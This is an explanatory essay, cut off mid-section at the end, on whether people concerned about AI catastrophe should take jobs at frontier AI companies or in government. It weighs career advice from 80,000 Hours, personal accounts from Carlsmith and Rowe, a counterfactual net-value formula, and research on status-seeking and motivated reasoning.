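# Proximity to power as a motive for joining AI companies and governments

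## What is the argument for influencing AI from the inside?

Many people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe go to work for the companies that build it, or for the governments that might restrain those companies. They expect to do more good as insiders, with a job, post or advisory role in an organisation whose decisions they hope to change, than as outsiders pressing for the same changes through research, campaigning, journalism or law. Most of the debate is about frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models.

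The debate has recently divided former allies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, the researchers and policy specialists who work on preventing catastrophic harm from AI. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and it listed on the stock market in November 2026. By then, some prominent members of that community had openly broken with it. More than 100 protesters stood outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety. Both sides tend to agree that the danger is serious, but they disagree about whether someone worried about it should work inside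 an AI company.

Insiders come in through company jobs, government posts and advisory roles. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a long-running career review from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, covers the company jobs. These include technical safety research, governance research, writing the company's rules for releasing new models, and information security, which includes protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In government, the main employers are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which struggle to recruit because they cannot match company pay. Advisory and oversight roles give people a say without making them employees. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, described one such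 role in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and the committee that oversees its handling of risk, and said that this was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

### The argument as four premises

People who make the argument rarely write out every step. In full it goes roughly like this:

1. A small number of people inside companies and governments make many of the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out.
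2. Access to those people, in the sense of being able to meet, brief or work alongside them, gives a person influence over what they decide.
3. Someone who worries about catastrophe would use that influence better than whoever would fill the role instead.
4. The resulting gain exceeds the harm the person does by working there, plus the good they would have done elsewhere.

If all four hold, the worried person should take the role.

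Few people dispute that the companies' decisions matter. Christiano pointed out that developers can slow down, share evidence about risk and work towards common safety standards without waiting for a law. Even people who want safety researchers to quit accept that insiders have advantages. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind current AI, granted in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026) that company staff have vastly more information and resources than the public.

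Access to a company is influence, strictly speaking, only if it lets a person change a decision that would otherwise have gone differently. Many of the advantages 80,000 Hours lists for working at a company, such as stronger models to experiment on, more computing power and better-informed colleagues, improve a researcher's own output. They are not evidence that the chief executive will delay a release because the researcher asked. Better research and influence are still connected, because research only protects people if developers use it. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, argued in a comment on the 80,000 Hours announcement of its revised review that safety researchers who kept their results from the companies and then unveiled a plan at the last minute would be very unlikely to succeed. An employee can get a result into a product more directly than an outsider,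 who must first persuade somebody inside to read the paper.

The claim about replacements strongly influences people already in the companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) described former colleagues who want to do right but feel caught, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop and they may take part in enormous harm if they carry on. Benton left for METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems, so he evidently did not find the concern about replacements decisive.

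The usual worry about harm is that a person who helps a frontier company succeed may speed up the arrival of dangerous systems and leave everyone less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours thinks this applies to the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, including sales, fundraising and communications, and calls it a big reason against working there.

### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

80,000 Hours published its review in June 2023 with the overall recommendation "it's complicated". It has since kept that recommendation but changed its reasoning.

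In its 2023 summary, 80,000 Hours listed three advantages of working at a leading AI company. Many roles had a high potential to reduce risk, the jobs built career capital (skills, contacts and credentials that are useful later), and an employee might be able to shape the company's approach to governance, security and standards. The third advantage is the argument for influencing AI from the inside. But 80,000 Hours was already doubtful about it, and told readers further down the page that they probably could not influence many specific decisions unless they were very senior or likely to become so. A good employee could, however, become part of the organisation's "conscience" and, in an extreme case, complain internally, blow the whistle or resign.

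Arden Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, explained why the organisation rewrote the page. The team decided to do so in May 2024, because events over the preceding year had made them more concerned about these jobs, and published the new text that August. Koehler's announcement did not itemise the events, but the revised review describes several, all at OpenAI:

- In autumn 2023 the nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned and replaced the board.
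- In spring 2024 several senior people on the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling very capable future systems, resigned and cited a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised them 20% of its computing power and reportedly did not deliver it. The company then dissolved the team.
- Until May 2024 OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it.

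The first two bear directly on whether access brings influence. A nonprofit board has about as much formal power over a company as any insider can hold, and the superalignment team had a public promise of resources. Neither got its way. (One company's bad year is thin evidence about the others, and the review is more positive about Anthropic.)

In the new summary, 80,000 Hours changed "many" high-potential roles to "some". Among the advantages, it replaced the line about shaping the company's approach with high pay and prestige. It also added the drawback that financial and social incentives might make it harder to think objectively about risk. The body now says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, though it can be a bonus for someone who expects to do good in other ways. The 2023 text already expressed doubts,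 so this is a smaller change of mind than the two summaries suggest, but the organisation did stop presenting influence as a reason to join and now treats it as a possible extra.

The current page keeps the August 2024 advice, with some later updates. It recommends avoiding jobs that do not target catastrophic risk, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership and structure a great deal. Its best example of influence concerns a company, Anthropic, which in 2023 adopted a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules for developing and releasing more capable models safely. Within about a year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had created similar frameworks. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's move seems to have influenced theirs. If so, the example supports building up a careful company, but it does not show how much any one employee contributed.

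More recently, 80,000 Hours has begun to address people who already work at AI companies. Its page *What should you do next?* tells frontier company staff that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", and gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, once a policy researcher there, founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. The last two used what they had gained at OpenAI after leaving it. These examples are consistent with the advice to newcomers, because someone can have influence worth using even if it was unwise to join for the sake of gaining it.

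All this advice rests on expert opinion rather than on tracking what insiders achieved. For a companion article, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should be open to jobs that also advance its capabilities. It received 11 answers, and they disagreed. Two later surveys informed the revision. 80,000 Hours also has ties to the companies it assesses. It discloses in a footnote that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

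### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) is an unusually full public account of one such decision. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, where he wrote about catastrophic risk from AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should think and behave.

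Carlsmith claimed only that working at Anthropic "might be" the best way for him to help, and that the idea was plausible enough to be worth testing. He thought his background suited the task, and that a document of this kind could matter in high-stakes ways he could not yet foresee. He also wanted to see up close how frontier AI development works, after years of writing about it from a distance. One objection he raised to his own job was that most of the danger of an AI takeover may come from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would leave most of the danger in place. He gave this some weight, but replied that a model could also do catastrophic harm while following its instructions exactly, and that the wording might affect how reliably a model obeys.

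He then asked whether Anthropic as a whole does more good than harm. He believed it does in expectation, though he was less sure than he would have liked. A frontier company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, publish what it finds and argue for regulation or a pause, and he thought Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He estimated that this outweighed its part in speeding up the race. However, he was wary of assuming that Anthropic would do the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. That caution matters a great deal because the most valuable decisions to influence, such as halting a training run or dropping out of the race, are often the most expensive for the company.

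Whether Anthropic is good for the world overall was "not a decisive crux" for Carlsmith. He conceded in a footnote that someone who joins an organisation should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful organisation will usually do harm. But a particular person's work there can do enough good to outweigh this harm. He knew people at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thought they were right to be there. A separate moral question is whether a person may take part in a harmful enterprise even for good results. Here he relied on what he called a reasonably strong intuition about people he knew.

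If Carlsmith is right, proving that a company makes the world worse doesn't show that a given person should refuse its job offer. This makes the argument for joining much harder to defeat. It also means the decision depends almost entirely on the person's estimate of their own effect.

Carlsmith chose to work at Anthropic even though he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. One commenter called his essay a full justification for not working there. His position is still coherent. He thinks a wiser world would forbid every company from building superintelligence. But he thinks others will go ahead anyway, so it doesn't follow that Anthropic should shut down or that nobody worried about safety should work there. He named several ways the job might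 distort his judgement and the precautions he meant to take. He wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking on that in public.

### Can one employee make a difference?

Some people in the AI safety community advise every engineer who asks about joining an AI company against it. They think nobody starting now could slow a company down from within. To do that, a new employee would have to win a position with real authority, keep their own views among colleagues who disagree, push the organisation against its commercial interest, and then survive the backlash long enough for the change to last. If, purely for illustration, each step had an independent 50% chance of success, all four would succeed one time in sixteen. Even then, only one company would slow down, and its competitors would carry on. Bengio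 similarly thinks that safety work inside the companies, taken as a whole, does too little to slow the race because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model.

Supporters of this approach reply that even a very small effect can be enough. If one additional capable safety researcher raised a company's chance of building a superintelligence that does what people want from 20% to 20.01%, nobody could detect the difference. But if humanity's survival depends on the outcome, that extra one chance in ten thousand is worth far more than most people achieve in a career. Most safety researchers are also trying to make what their employer builds less dangerous, rather than to slow the company down, so some of the obstacles to stopping a company don't apply to their work.

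This reply answers the claim that one person is too small to matter, but it is weaker against the claim that one person may do harm. Safety work can make models more useful and so speed up their development. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It helped developers control their models, but it has arguably sped up the whole field. If the researcher who adds 0.01 percentage points to one company's odds also brings superintelligence forward, and the lost time lowers everyone else's odds by 0.02 points, the researcher has done harm overall. In the same comment thread, Nanda suggested asking how much a piece of work advances capabilities relative to safety, since he could hardly think of useful safety work that did not advance capabilities at all. That seems the right comparison, but both quantities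 are tiny and nobody has measured them.

Much of the disagreement is about technology. People who believe that the companies' present methods could, with effort, produce a safe superintelligence think a new employee can improve the odds, while those who believe the methods are bound to fail think the employee can only speed up AI development. Two people can therefore agree entirely about an applicant's talent and honesty and still give opposite advice.

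The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by a commenter beneath Koehler's announcement, takes a position between the two. He found it very reasonable to take a safety job at a company after checking that its safety work is legitimate. But he called it indefensible for anyone who shares his view of the danger to build more capable models at OpenAI or Google DeepMind to gain career capital or influence the company for the better. On this view, the argument for influencing AI from the inside doesn't justify taking the most common jobs.

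### Replaceability

All these arguments depend heavily on a comparison with whoever would take the job instead. Replaceability is the degree to which that person would have done the same things. If they would have done exactly the same, taking the job changes nothing at the company.

80,000 Hours sees little merit in the common excuse that any harmful work will get done regardless because so many candidates apply. A company that makes someone an offer presumably thinks they will do the work better than the next candidate, and doing harmful work better increases the harm. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that talent is scarce, so that an extra recruit adds to the total amount of work done. The organisation concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor.

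One reader disputed that conclusion in the comments on Koehler's announcement, calling the question pivotal and saying the review had covered only half of it. The reader argued that even in a job that speeds up AI, a safety-conscious engineer might cooperate more with the safety team than whoever would otherwise get the job, or raise concerns with the leadership. If those effects outweigh the harm of speeding up AI, people worried about AI should apply for such jobs too, perhaps most of all at the less careful companies.

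The objection is partly right, but the inside argument can't drop replaceability altogether, because it depends on a difference between the two candidates. An applicant does have to apply the idea consistently. They can't just assume that the runner-up would have done all of the harm and none of the good, which would require someone with equal skill and worse motives. How likely such a person is depends on the job. For a job on a safety team, the next candidate probably also cares about safety, so the applicant's advantage is small unless they are much more able. It may be larger for roles that demand rare expertise, which 80,000 Hours describes as very hard to fill. For a job building more capable models, the next candidate may well care less about safety. The difference in motives is greatest there, but so is the harm that comes with the work, and most advisers warn against taking these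 jobs.

An estimate of the effect of taking a job should also include what both the applicant and the runner-up would do otherwise. If the runner-up would leave good safety research at a nonprofit to take the company job, an applicant who accepts it indirectly keeps a researcher at the nonprofit and deserves some credit for that. If the applicant would struggle to find funding outside the company, the field loses a worker when they decline. These effects can favor either accepting or declining, and estimating them soon becomes guesswork. To that extent, 80,000 Hours' reluctance to model them is sensible.

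### The argument as a sum

A short formula holds the premises together. Take a single decision that an insider hopes to change, and let V be the value of changing it. Let p_self be the chance that the insider would change it, and p_other the chance that their replacement would. If the person takes the role, the expected gain from the decision is V × p_self, less whatever harm their work adds. If they decline, the replacement still produces an expected gain of V × p_other, and the person does something useful elsewhere. Subtracting the second case from the first gives:

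**net value = V × (p_self − p_other) − C**

Here C is the harm the person causes beyond what their replacement would have caused, plus the value of the best alternative they give up. The whole expression is the person's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens and what would have happened had they not taken the role. The same formula works for someone who contributes through research rather than persuasion, if p_self and p_other are the chances that the person and their replacement would produce the result that matters.

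Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100 units and C is 1 unit. An applicant believes they have a 5% chance of changing the decision, against 3% for the runner-up. The net value of joining is then 100 × 0.02 − 1, or +1, so the applicant should join. But if the applicant's real chance is 3.5%, the net value is 100 × 0.005 − 1, or −0.5, and joining does harm. The applicant's break-even chance is 4%.

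| Invented case | V | p_self | p_other | C | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the applicant believes | 100 | 5% | 3% | 1 | +1 |
| Break-even | 100 | 4% | 3% | 1 | 0 |
| Applicant overrated their own chance | 100 | 3.5% | 3% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Applicant underrated the runner-up | 100 | 5% | 4.5% | 1 | −0.5 |
| Applicant overlooked a better alternative | 100 | 5% | 3% | 3 | −1 |

An error of 1.5 percentage points is enough to reverse the answer, and nobody can tell from their own experience at work whether their chance of changing a decision is 5% or 3.5%. Most insiders will face only a few decisions of this size.

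Higher stakes don't necessarily make any edge over the runner-up worth having, because C usually grows with V. If V is 1,000 instead of 100 and everything else stays as in the third row, the net value is +4. But if V is the value of avoiding a global catastrophe, C also depends on the odds of that catastrophe, which the person may worsen by speeding up AI and by giving up good work at a nonprofit or a government institute. C can then be written as V × c, where c is the total change in those odds from both effects. The formula becomes V × (p_self − p_other − c), so the size of V no longer affects the sign. High stakes would make even a tiny edge matter, but they aren't evidence that the person has one. Joining helps if the person's edge over their replacement exceeds c.

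The alternatives in C have probably been growing too. 80,000 Hours notes that there are many more promising places to work on AI risk outside the companies than there used to be. Bengio reported that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He was recruiting for it in the same letter that urged company staff to leave, so he, like the companies, has an interest in where they choose to work.

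Outsiders can at least argue about most of these quantities. They can debate how much a decision matters, look at who else a company hires, and compare the work that nonprofits and government institutes produce. They have much less to go on for p_self, which depends on private conversations, the person's standing with their managers, and decisions the public may never hear about. In practice, insiders estimate p_self for themselves, and rarely as an explicit number. When he joined OpenAI's board, Christiano estimated the risk of catastrophe at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Carlsmith also gave a rough probability of disaster, but neither gave a figure for his own chance of changing what his company would do.

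## Why does closeness to power attract people?

People can greatly enjoy working near those who make decisions about AI, even if they never change one of those decisions. High salaries explain some of the attraction of frontier AI companies. But much of what people gain from being close to power isn't money, and they could get a good part of it in a modestly paid government job.

Prestige is the most obvious of these rewards. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, organisations such as DeepMind drew idealistic researchers in the early 2010s partly because they offered more prestige than universities could. (Transformer covers AI and is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, Carlsmith's former employer.) The field has since become hard to enter. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three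 years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

A job can also bring someone into a small social group. Transformer reports that almost every AI safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a frontier company. Someone who turns down an offer from a frontier company may miss out on their friends' daily conversations, the company of people they admire, and early knowledge of what the newest models can do. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that some researchers feel their work is less relevant without access to those models. However, some company employees say they have little more access than academics do.

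Closeness to power also gives people a sense of taking part in history. Anyone who thinks AI may determine humanity's future will probably feel that a job at a frontier company matters more than a job almost anywhere else. Carlsmith's wish to see the work up close is an ordinary and sympathetic form of this attraction.

All these rewards can also help a person do good. People return calls from someone with prestige, and early knowledge improves research. But an insider enjoys the rewards every working day and may get a chance to change an important decision only once in several years.

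### Lewis's "inner ring"

The classic account of this attraction is *The Inner Ring* (1944), a lecture to students in London by the novelist and literary scholar C. S. Lewis. He began with a scene from *War and Peace* in which a general has to wait while a captain chats with a second lieutenant. The lieutenant realises that the army has an unwritten hierarchy besides the official one, and decides to be guided by it. Lewis called the group at the centre of such a hierarchy an inner ring. Nobody formally admits or expels its members, and some people still believe they belong after the others have dropped them.

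Lewis thought the desire to belong to an inner circle was one of the strongest motives in most people's lives, and that it didn't depend on wanting money or social rank. A man may long to join four or five friends around a stove in an artist's studio because they are "the people who know", and an invitation from a duchess would not console him for being left out. People often hide the desire from themselves. They complain about staying late for some important task, but they would be much unhappier if nobody had asked them.

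C. S. Lewis did not think inner rings were bad in themselves, since some discussions have to be confidential and colleagues naturally become friends. He objected to the desire to get in, partly because it leads decent people into small compromises. Over a drink or a coffee, someone whose friendship the newcomer wants casually suggests doing something wrong, something that "we always do" and that outsiders would make a fuss about. The newcomer is drawn in, "not by desire for gain or ease", but because they can't bear to be shut out again, and the next request goes a little further.

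His other reason was that nobody can satisfy the desire. A ring loses its charm once a person is inside it, and they start looking for another. In a company as large as Anthropic, a new researcher may find that the job has only brought them into the outermost ring.

Lewis advised his listeners to care about the work instead and become "sound craftsmen", whom other good craftsmen would respect. This advice suits a researcher who joins a company to run better experiments, or, in Lewis's own example, someone who joins a musical society because they love music. It is less useful to people who make the inside argument, because they hope to influence the company's policy, and Lewis admitted that his craftsmen would not shape their profession's policy.

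The lecture contains no evidence beyond an appeal to the listeners' own memories. Psychologists and economists have since tested parts of the idea.

### Do people want status for its own sake?

*Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* (Anderson, Hildreth and Howland, 2015) reviews studies from several fields, including psychology, economics and public health. It defines status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that people give to someone who seems useful to them. Power is the ability to influence others by controlling resources or punishing them, and belonging means being liked and accepted. A junior adviser who briefs a minister may therefore gain a lot of status among friends but no power.

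Anderson and colleagues concluded in their review that the desire for status is a fundamental motive and doesn't merely derive from the need to belong. People's well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on how much others respect them, and people prefer surroundings that offer them more respect. Some psychologists disagree that the motive is fundamental, and several well-known lists of basic human motives leave status out. What earns status depends on what a group values. The review cites a university research group in the 1950s where technical skill brought status and income did not. So people who care little for money may still want very much to impress their own circle, and in a circle worried about AI, a job close to decisions about AI may impress people.

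In two sets of experiments, people gave up money for such rewards. In the first, reported in the 1999 working paper *Status as a Valued Resource* by Huberman, Loch and Önçüler, 80 American students played a card game in groups of four. Each student received 30 cards and decided how many to send to the experimenter, who drew one at random from the group's pile. The owner of that card won the first round and was the only one to enter a lottery for $20. Their chance of getting the money was the number of cards they had kept, divided by 30. Sending more cards therefore made a player more likely to win the first round but less likely to win the lottery.

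In one version of the experiment, the experimenter announced the first-round winner and encouraged the others to congratulate them. Students sent an average of 17.72 cards, compared with 16.09 when there was no announcement. If all four players had cared only about the money, and expected the others to care only about it too, each would have sent about 13. At the observed averages, each group's expected winnings were roughly a dollar lower with the announcement than without it.

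The whole effect came from the men, whose average rose from 16.68 cards to 19.70. The women's average hardly changed, going from 15.31 to 15.25. Huberman and colleagues could not tell whether the women cared less about status or just didn't enjoy that kind of attention (one female winner said she was a bit embarrassed). Another possible explanation for the result is that, by promising congratulations, the experimenter suggested to students that the first round was the one to win.

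The other experiments are closer to the situation of an adviser. In *Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence* (Hertz, Tyropoulou and colleagues, 2020), participants competed with a rival to advise a client about which of two urns hid a coin. In each round the client chose one adviser and followed that adviser's guess. Afterwards the participant could give up a little of their pay to make the client more likely to choose them next time. Being chosen earned them nothing, so anyone who cared only about money should never have paid. In a control experiment, paying only gave participants a better chance of seeing whom the client had chosen.

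| Experiment | What a payment improved | Paid at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1, online | Chance of being chosen | 39 of 49 (80%) |
| 2, laboratory | Chance of being chosen | 38 of 49 (78%) |
| 3, online control | Chance of seeing the client's choice | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| 4, online, payment before the result | Chance of being chosen | 35 of 53 (66%) |

The control makes it unlikely that people paid simply because the option was there. But participants in the first experiment paid in only 12.1% of rounds on average, or about 12 cents out of a possible $5. Also, the client and the rival were computer programs, although the laboratory participants thought they were playing with one another.

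Hertz and colleagues found that people were most likely to pay after the client had ignored them and their advice had turned out to be right. They interpreted this as a wish to advertise one's competence. It could equally be a wish to help a client who had done badly by ignoring good advice, and the design doesn't rule this out. Similarly, an insider at an AI company who was right about a danger, and whom the leadership ignored, has both a selfish and an unselfish reason to want more influence.

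Insiders' motives are even harder to infer from their choices than the participants' are, because a frontier AI company offers both money and influence, and accepting a job there doesn't necessarily show which one a person wanted more.

### Rowe's thought experiment

Abraham Rowe (2026), in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, tried to separate the two in his imagination. Rowe belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks to do the most good and whose donors fund much of the work on AI safety. He once drafted a post about his concerns over Carrick Flynn's election campaign, which he thought showed the movement's values slipping. This was about six months before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had given heavily to EA causes. Rowe regretted not publishing the post. By May 2026, the movement was expecting large donations from people who had made money at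 Anthropic, and he felt the same unease again.

Employers had offered him jobs that they described as impactful. The jobs paid far more than he needed, and he saw no clear benefit to the world. He felt daily pressure to move to San Francisco, where people told him he could multiply his influence over the future by 10 to 1,000. He thought this was an extraordinary claim without extraordinary evidence. He was leaving his job to start a charity with a narrow, concrete purpose, and every comparison on paper suggested that this was the best thing he could do. Yet people in his own community kept giving him the sense that he was making a mistake.

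He then imagined that the more glamorous jobs brought him no nearer to power, or that they paid no more than he already earned. In either case, he wrote, they lost all their appeal. He called being tempted by them at all a corruption of his spirit. He added that it would be a "glorious coincidence" if his most interesting, enjoyable and prestigious option also did the most good.

Rowe considered Anthropic a legitimate company with many thoughtful and generous staff, and did not think anyone there was committing an enormous fraud. He expected the new money to do good on the whole. He wrote that perhaps he simply fitted in less well with a changing movement.

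Cutting the salary in the thought experiment leaves the good that a job does almost unchanged, apart from whatever the person would have donated. Neither p_self nor p_other changes in the previous section's formula for net value. So if Rowe had wanted these jobs mainly for the good they would do, they should have been nearly as attractive at his present pay. They weren't, which is fairly strong evidence that something else attracted him.

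Taking away the closeness to power is less informative, because power is also a means of doing good. An adviser whom nobody important listens to has a lower p_self, and a perfectly unselfish person would lose interest in the job for that reason alone. To isolate the attraction of access itself, Rowe would have to keep the influence and remove everything else. He could imagine writing an anonymous memo that changes the same decision, never meeting the people who read it, and never telling anyone. If that job seemed dull and the original exciting, the good he would do couldn't explain the difference, because it is the same in both.

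Either change was enough to put Rowe off. A job close to power didn't tempt him at his current salary, so his essay, taken literally, describes an attraction to power and money together rather than to power alone.

We can't learn much about other people from one person's reaction to imaginary jobs, and Rowe had unusually good job prospects. A commenter on the essay pointed out that probably thousands of well-qualified people in the movement can't get a single job in it. They aren't choosing between a charity and several glamorous offers.

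Other readers questioned how he interpreted his feelings. Mjreard suggested that people who recommended the San Francisco jobs might simply disagree with him about what does the most good, and that it was better to argue about particular projects than about the mood of a community. Ben West said he knew of few clear cases of money or power corrupting someone, and that the people he knew who had gone to work on making models more capable seemed inclined to think such work acceptable from the start. Another commenter, calebp, replied that if power did corrupt thoughtful people, they would still offer reasons that were hard to dismiss, so West's standard of evidence might miss most cases. That's a fair point, but people whom power hasn't corrupted would also offer good reasons, so an insider's good reasons are weak evidence either way.

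In the same discussion, Michael Townsend, who had moved from promoting charitable giving to working on AI, raised the opposite worry that people troubled by power might retreat to morally simpler work that achieves less. Outsiders also have non-financial rewards. Rowe wrote that he had always valued how demanding effective altruism was, and somebody who feels that way may be attracted to a job partly because it is hard and badly paid.

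### Ngo's claim about the AI safety community

People can also seek power without especially enjoying it. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024), who then worked at OpenAI, argued that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. His examples included raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and favouring people who worry about AI when awarding jobs and grants.

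Ngo said this did not imply that people in the community were selfish or power-hungry, or even that their strategies were wrong. He attributed the pattern to how they think. They judge actions by their results, and power helps with almost any result. They feel strong urgency and responsibility, and many believe the rest of the world will act too late. They also focus on elites more than most movements do. On this account, such reasoning alone could lead someone to work in a minister's office. But he added that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust stated motives that lead to the same actions as self-interest would.

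Many readers disputed the comparison with other movements. Environmentalists have also courted elites, warned of looming deadlines and tried to reorganise whole economies, and nobody has measured which movement seeks power more. Ngo replied that he had only said "most other advocacy groups" and had named specific features that set AI safety apart. His comparison is reasonable, but it is still an impression.

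Others thought his definition was too broad. If an ordinary person goes to a networking event to find a job in housing policy, hardly anyone would call that power-seeking. Ngo answered that going to one such event doesn't count, but habitually pitching oneself to every powerful person in reach does, just as a million grains of sand make a heap though one grain doesn't. Critics also objected that he had grouped together people who distrust and even work against each other, and that urging a government to restrict AI gives power to the government rather than to the person urging it. This last objection seems right for most campaigners, but it is weaker for people who expect to staff the agency that enforces the rules.

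Several people thought it odd to hear this from an employee of OpenAI, a company seeking far more power than any advocacy group. Ngo added to the post that he worked there and that AI companies are strongly power-seeking too. In a comment, Will Aldred drew a different lesson and suggested that if struggles over AI are going to get harder to win, the community should to some degree get better at winning them.

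The rest of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* is about the backlash that power-seeking provokes, and some readers think this part has held up less well. One who later reviewed the LessWrong copy gave it a score of zero, arguing that American politics would polarise the issue whatever the community did. That criticism does not dispute the post's description of how the community behaves.

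### What do people who join say?

There is little direct evidence about why people take jobs at AI companies or in AI policy. Most of it consists of personal accounts, such as Carlsmith's and Rowe's, by people who chose to write about their motives and are probably more reflective than average. West offered some second-hand evidence in his exchange with calebp. The most common explanation he had heard from people who regretted working on making models more capable was that they knew they disagreed with the leadership but thought leaving would be even worse. They may have stayed because they believed they were useful there, but someone who stayed for the prestige and the people around them would also want to believe that.

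Surveys of students only partly explain why closeness to power attracts people. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) examines how computer science students in Canada and the United States look for jobs. Its survey received 129 complete or partial responses, and its main results cover the 90 people who were in their fourth year or had recently graduated. Of these 90, 65% had applied to at least one large technology company, and 48% had no concern about the military using their work. These figures show where young programmers apply and what they will tolerate, but not whether prestige or influence attracted them. They also aren't specific to frontier AI companies, whose recruits are often older and more specialised.

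Asking staff directly why they took their jobs would be of limited use, since few people will admit to a researcher, or to themselves, that they wanted to be near important people. A better survey would offer them pairs of hypothetical jobs with the same pay and the same effect on the world, where only one job in each pair includes meetings with important people.

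## Does a self-serving motive weaken the case for joining?

Even if such a survey showed that most people who join frontier AI companies like being near the powerful, they could still be right to join. Many good surgeons enjoy admiration. But the survey would affect how much other people should learn from a clever, well-informed person's considered decision to join.

In philosophy, a debunking argument is an attempt to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. Here the argument is roughly that the person wanted the job so much that they would have concluded "I should join" whether or not joining was best, so their conclusion is weak evidence that it was. Looking back on the decision has the same problem, because the reasons they remember are ones they found when they already wanted the job.

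### Suspicious convergence

Rowe called it a "glorious coincidence" if his most enjoyable option also did the most good. Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in effective altruism, explained in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* why such coincidences should be rare. He imagined a man called Oliver who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver replies that giving to the opera is best for that too.

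The suspicion has a statistical basis. Suppose someone scores 20 options on two unrelated scales. The option that comes top on one scale has a one in 20 chance of coming top on the other. Most pairs of scales are loosely related, so the top option on one usually does fairly well on the other but seldom comes top on both. A fast serve helps a tennis player, for example, but the players with the fastest serves aren't the best players. At the extremes, people often get more of one thing by giving up some of the other. Many options also score just below the top on the first scale, and one of them will probably do better on everything else that counts.

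A job applicant can rate a job separately on its prestige, pay and enjoyment and on the good it does for the world. Someone who has always wanted to build cutting-edge AI may become convinced that it could kill everyone, and then conclude that the best response is to take a job building it. That person is in much the same position as Oliver. Gregory Lewis thought it was a telling sign when someone's beliefs changed a lot but their plans stayed the same. He noticed that people who took up effective altruism often kept their existing careers and found new reasons for them, and he doubted that his own decision to stay in medicine was really based on its merits.

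He also wrote that convergence is less surprising if there are few options, if the scales are closely related, or if a few options are far better than the rest. Insiders can appeal to all three. Someone choosing between one company and one nonprofit shouldn't be surprised if the job they prefer is also the more useful one. Frontier AI companies are prestigious largely because what they build matters so much, which is also why a job there might do a lot of good.

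This is a good reply, but it only explains why jobs at these companies tend to score well on both scales. It doesn't show that a particular job comes first on both. The claim that a job is one of several good options requires much less of a coincidence. Carlsmith came closer to this weaker claim when he wrote that Anthropic "might be" the best place for him.

### What experiments on motivated reasoning have found

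A suspicious coincidence is a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't show that wishes change conclusions. Psychologists use the term motivated reasoning for weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the classic review, concluded that people are more likely to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for support, and they feel objective because they don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different facts and rules.

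In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Among men, consumption made no difference. The comparison with men matters because heavy coffee drinkers of both sexes presumably began with similar beliefs about coffee, but only the women had something to fear from the article.

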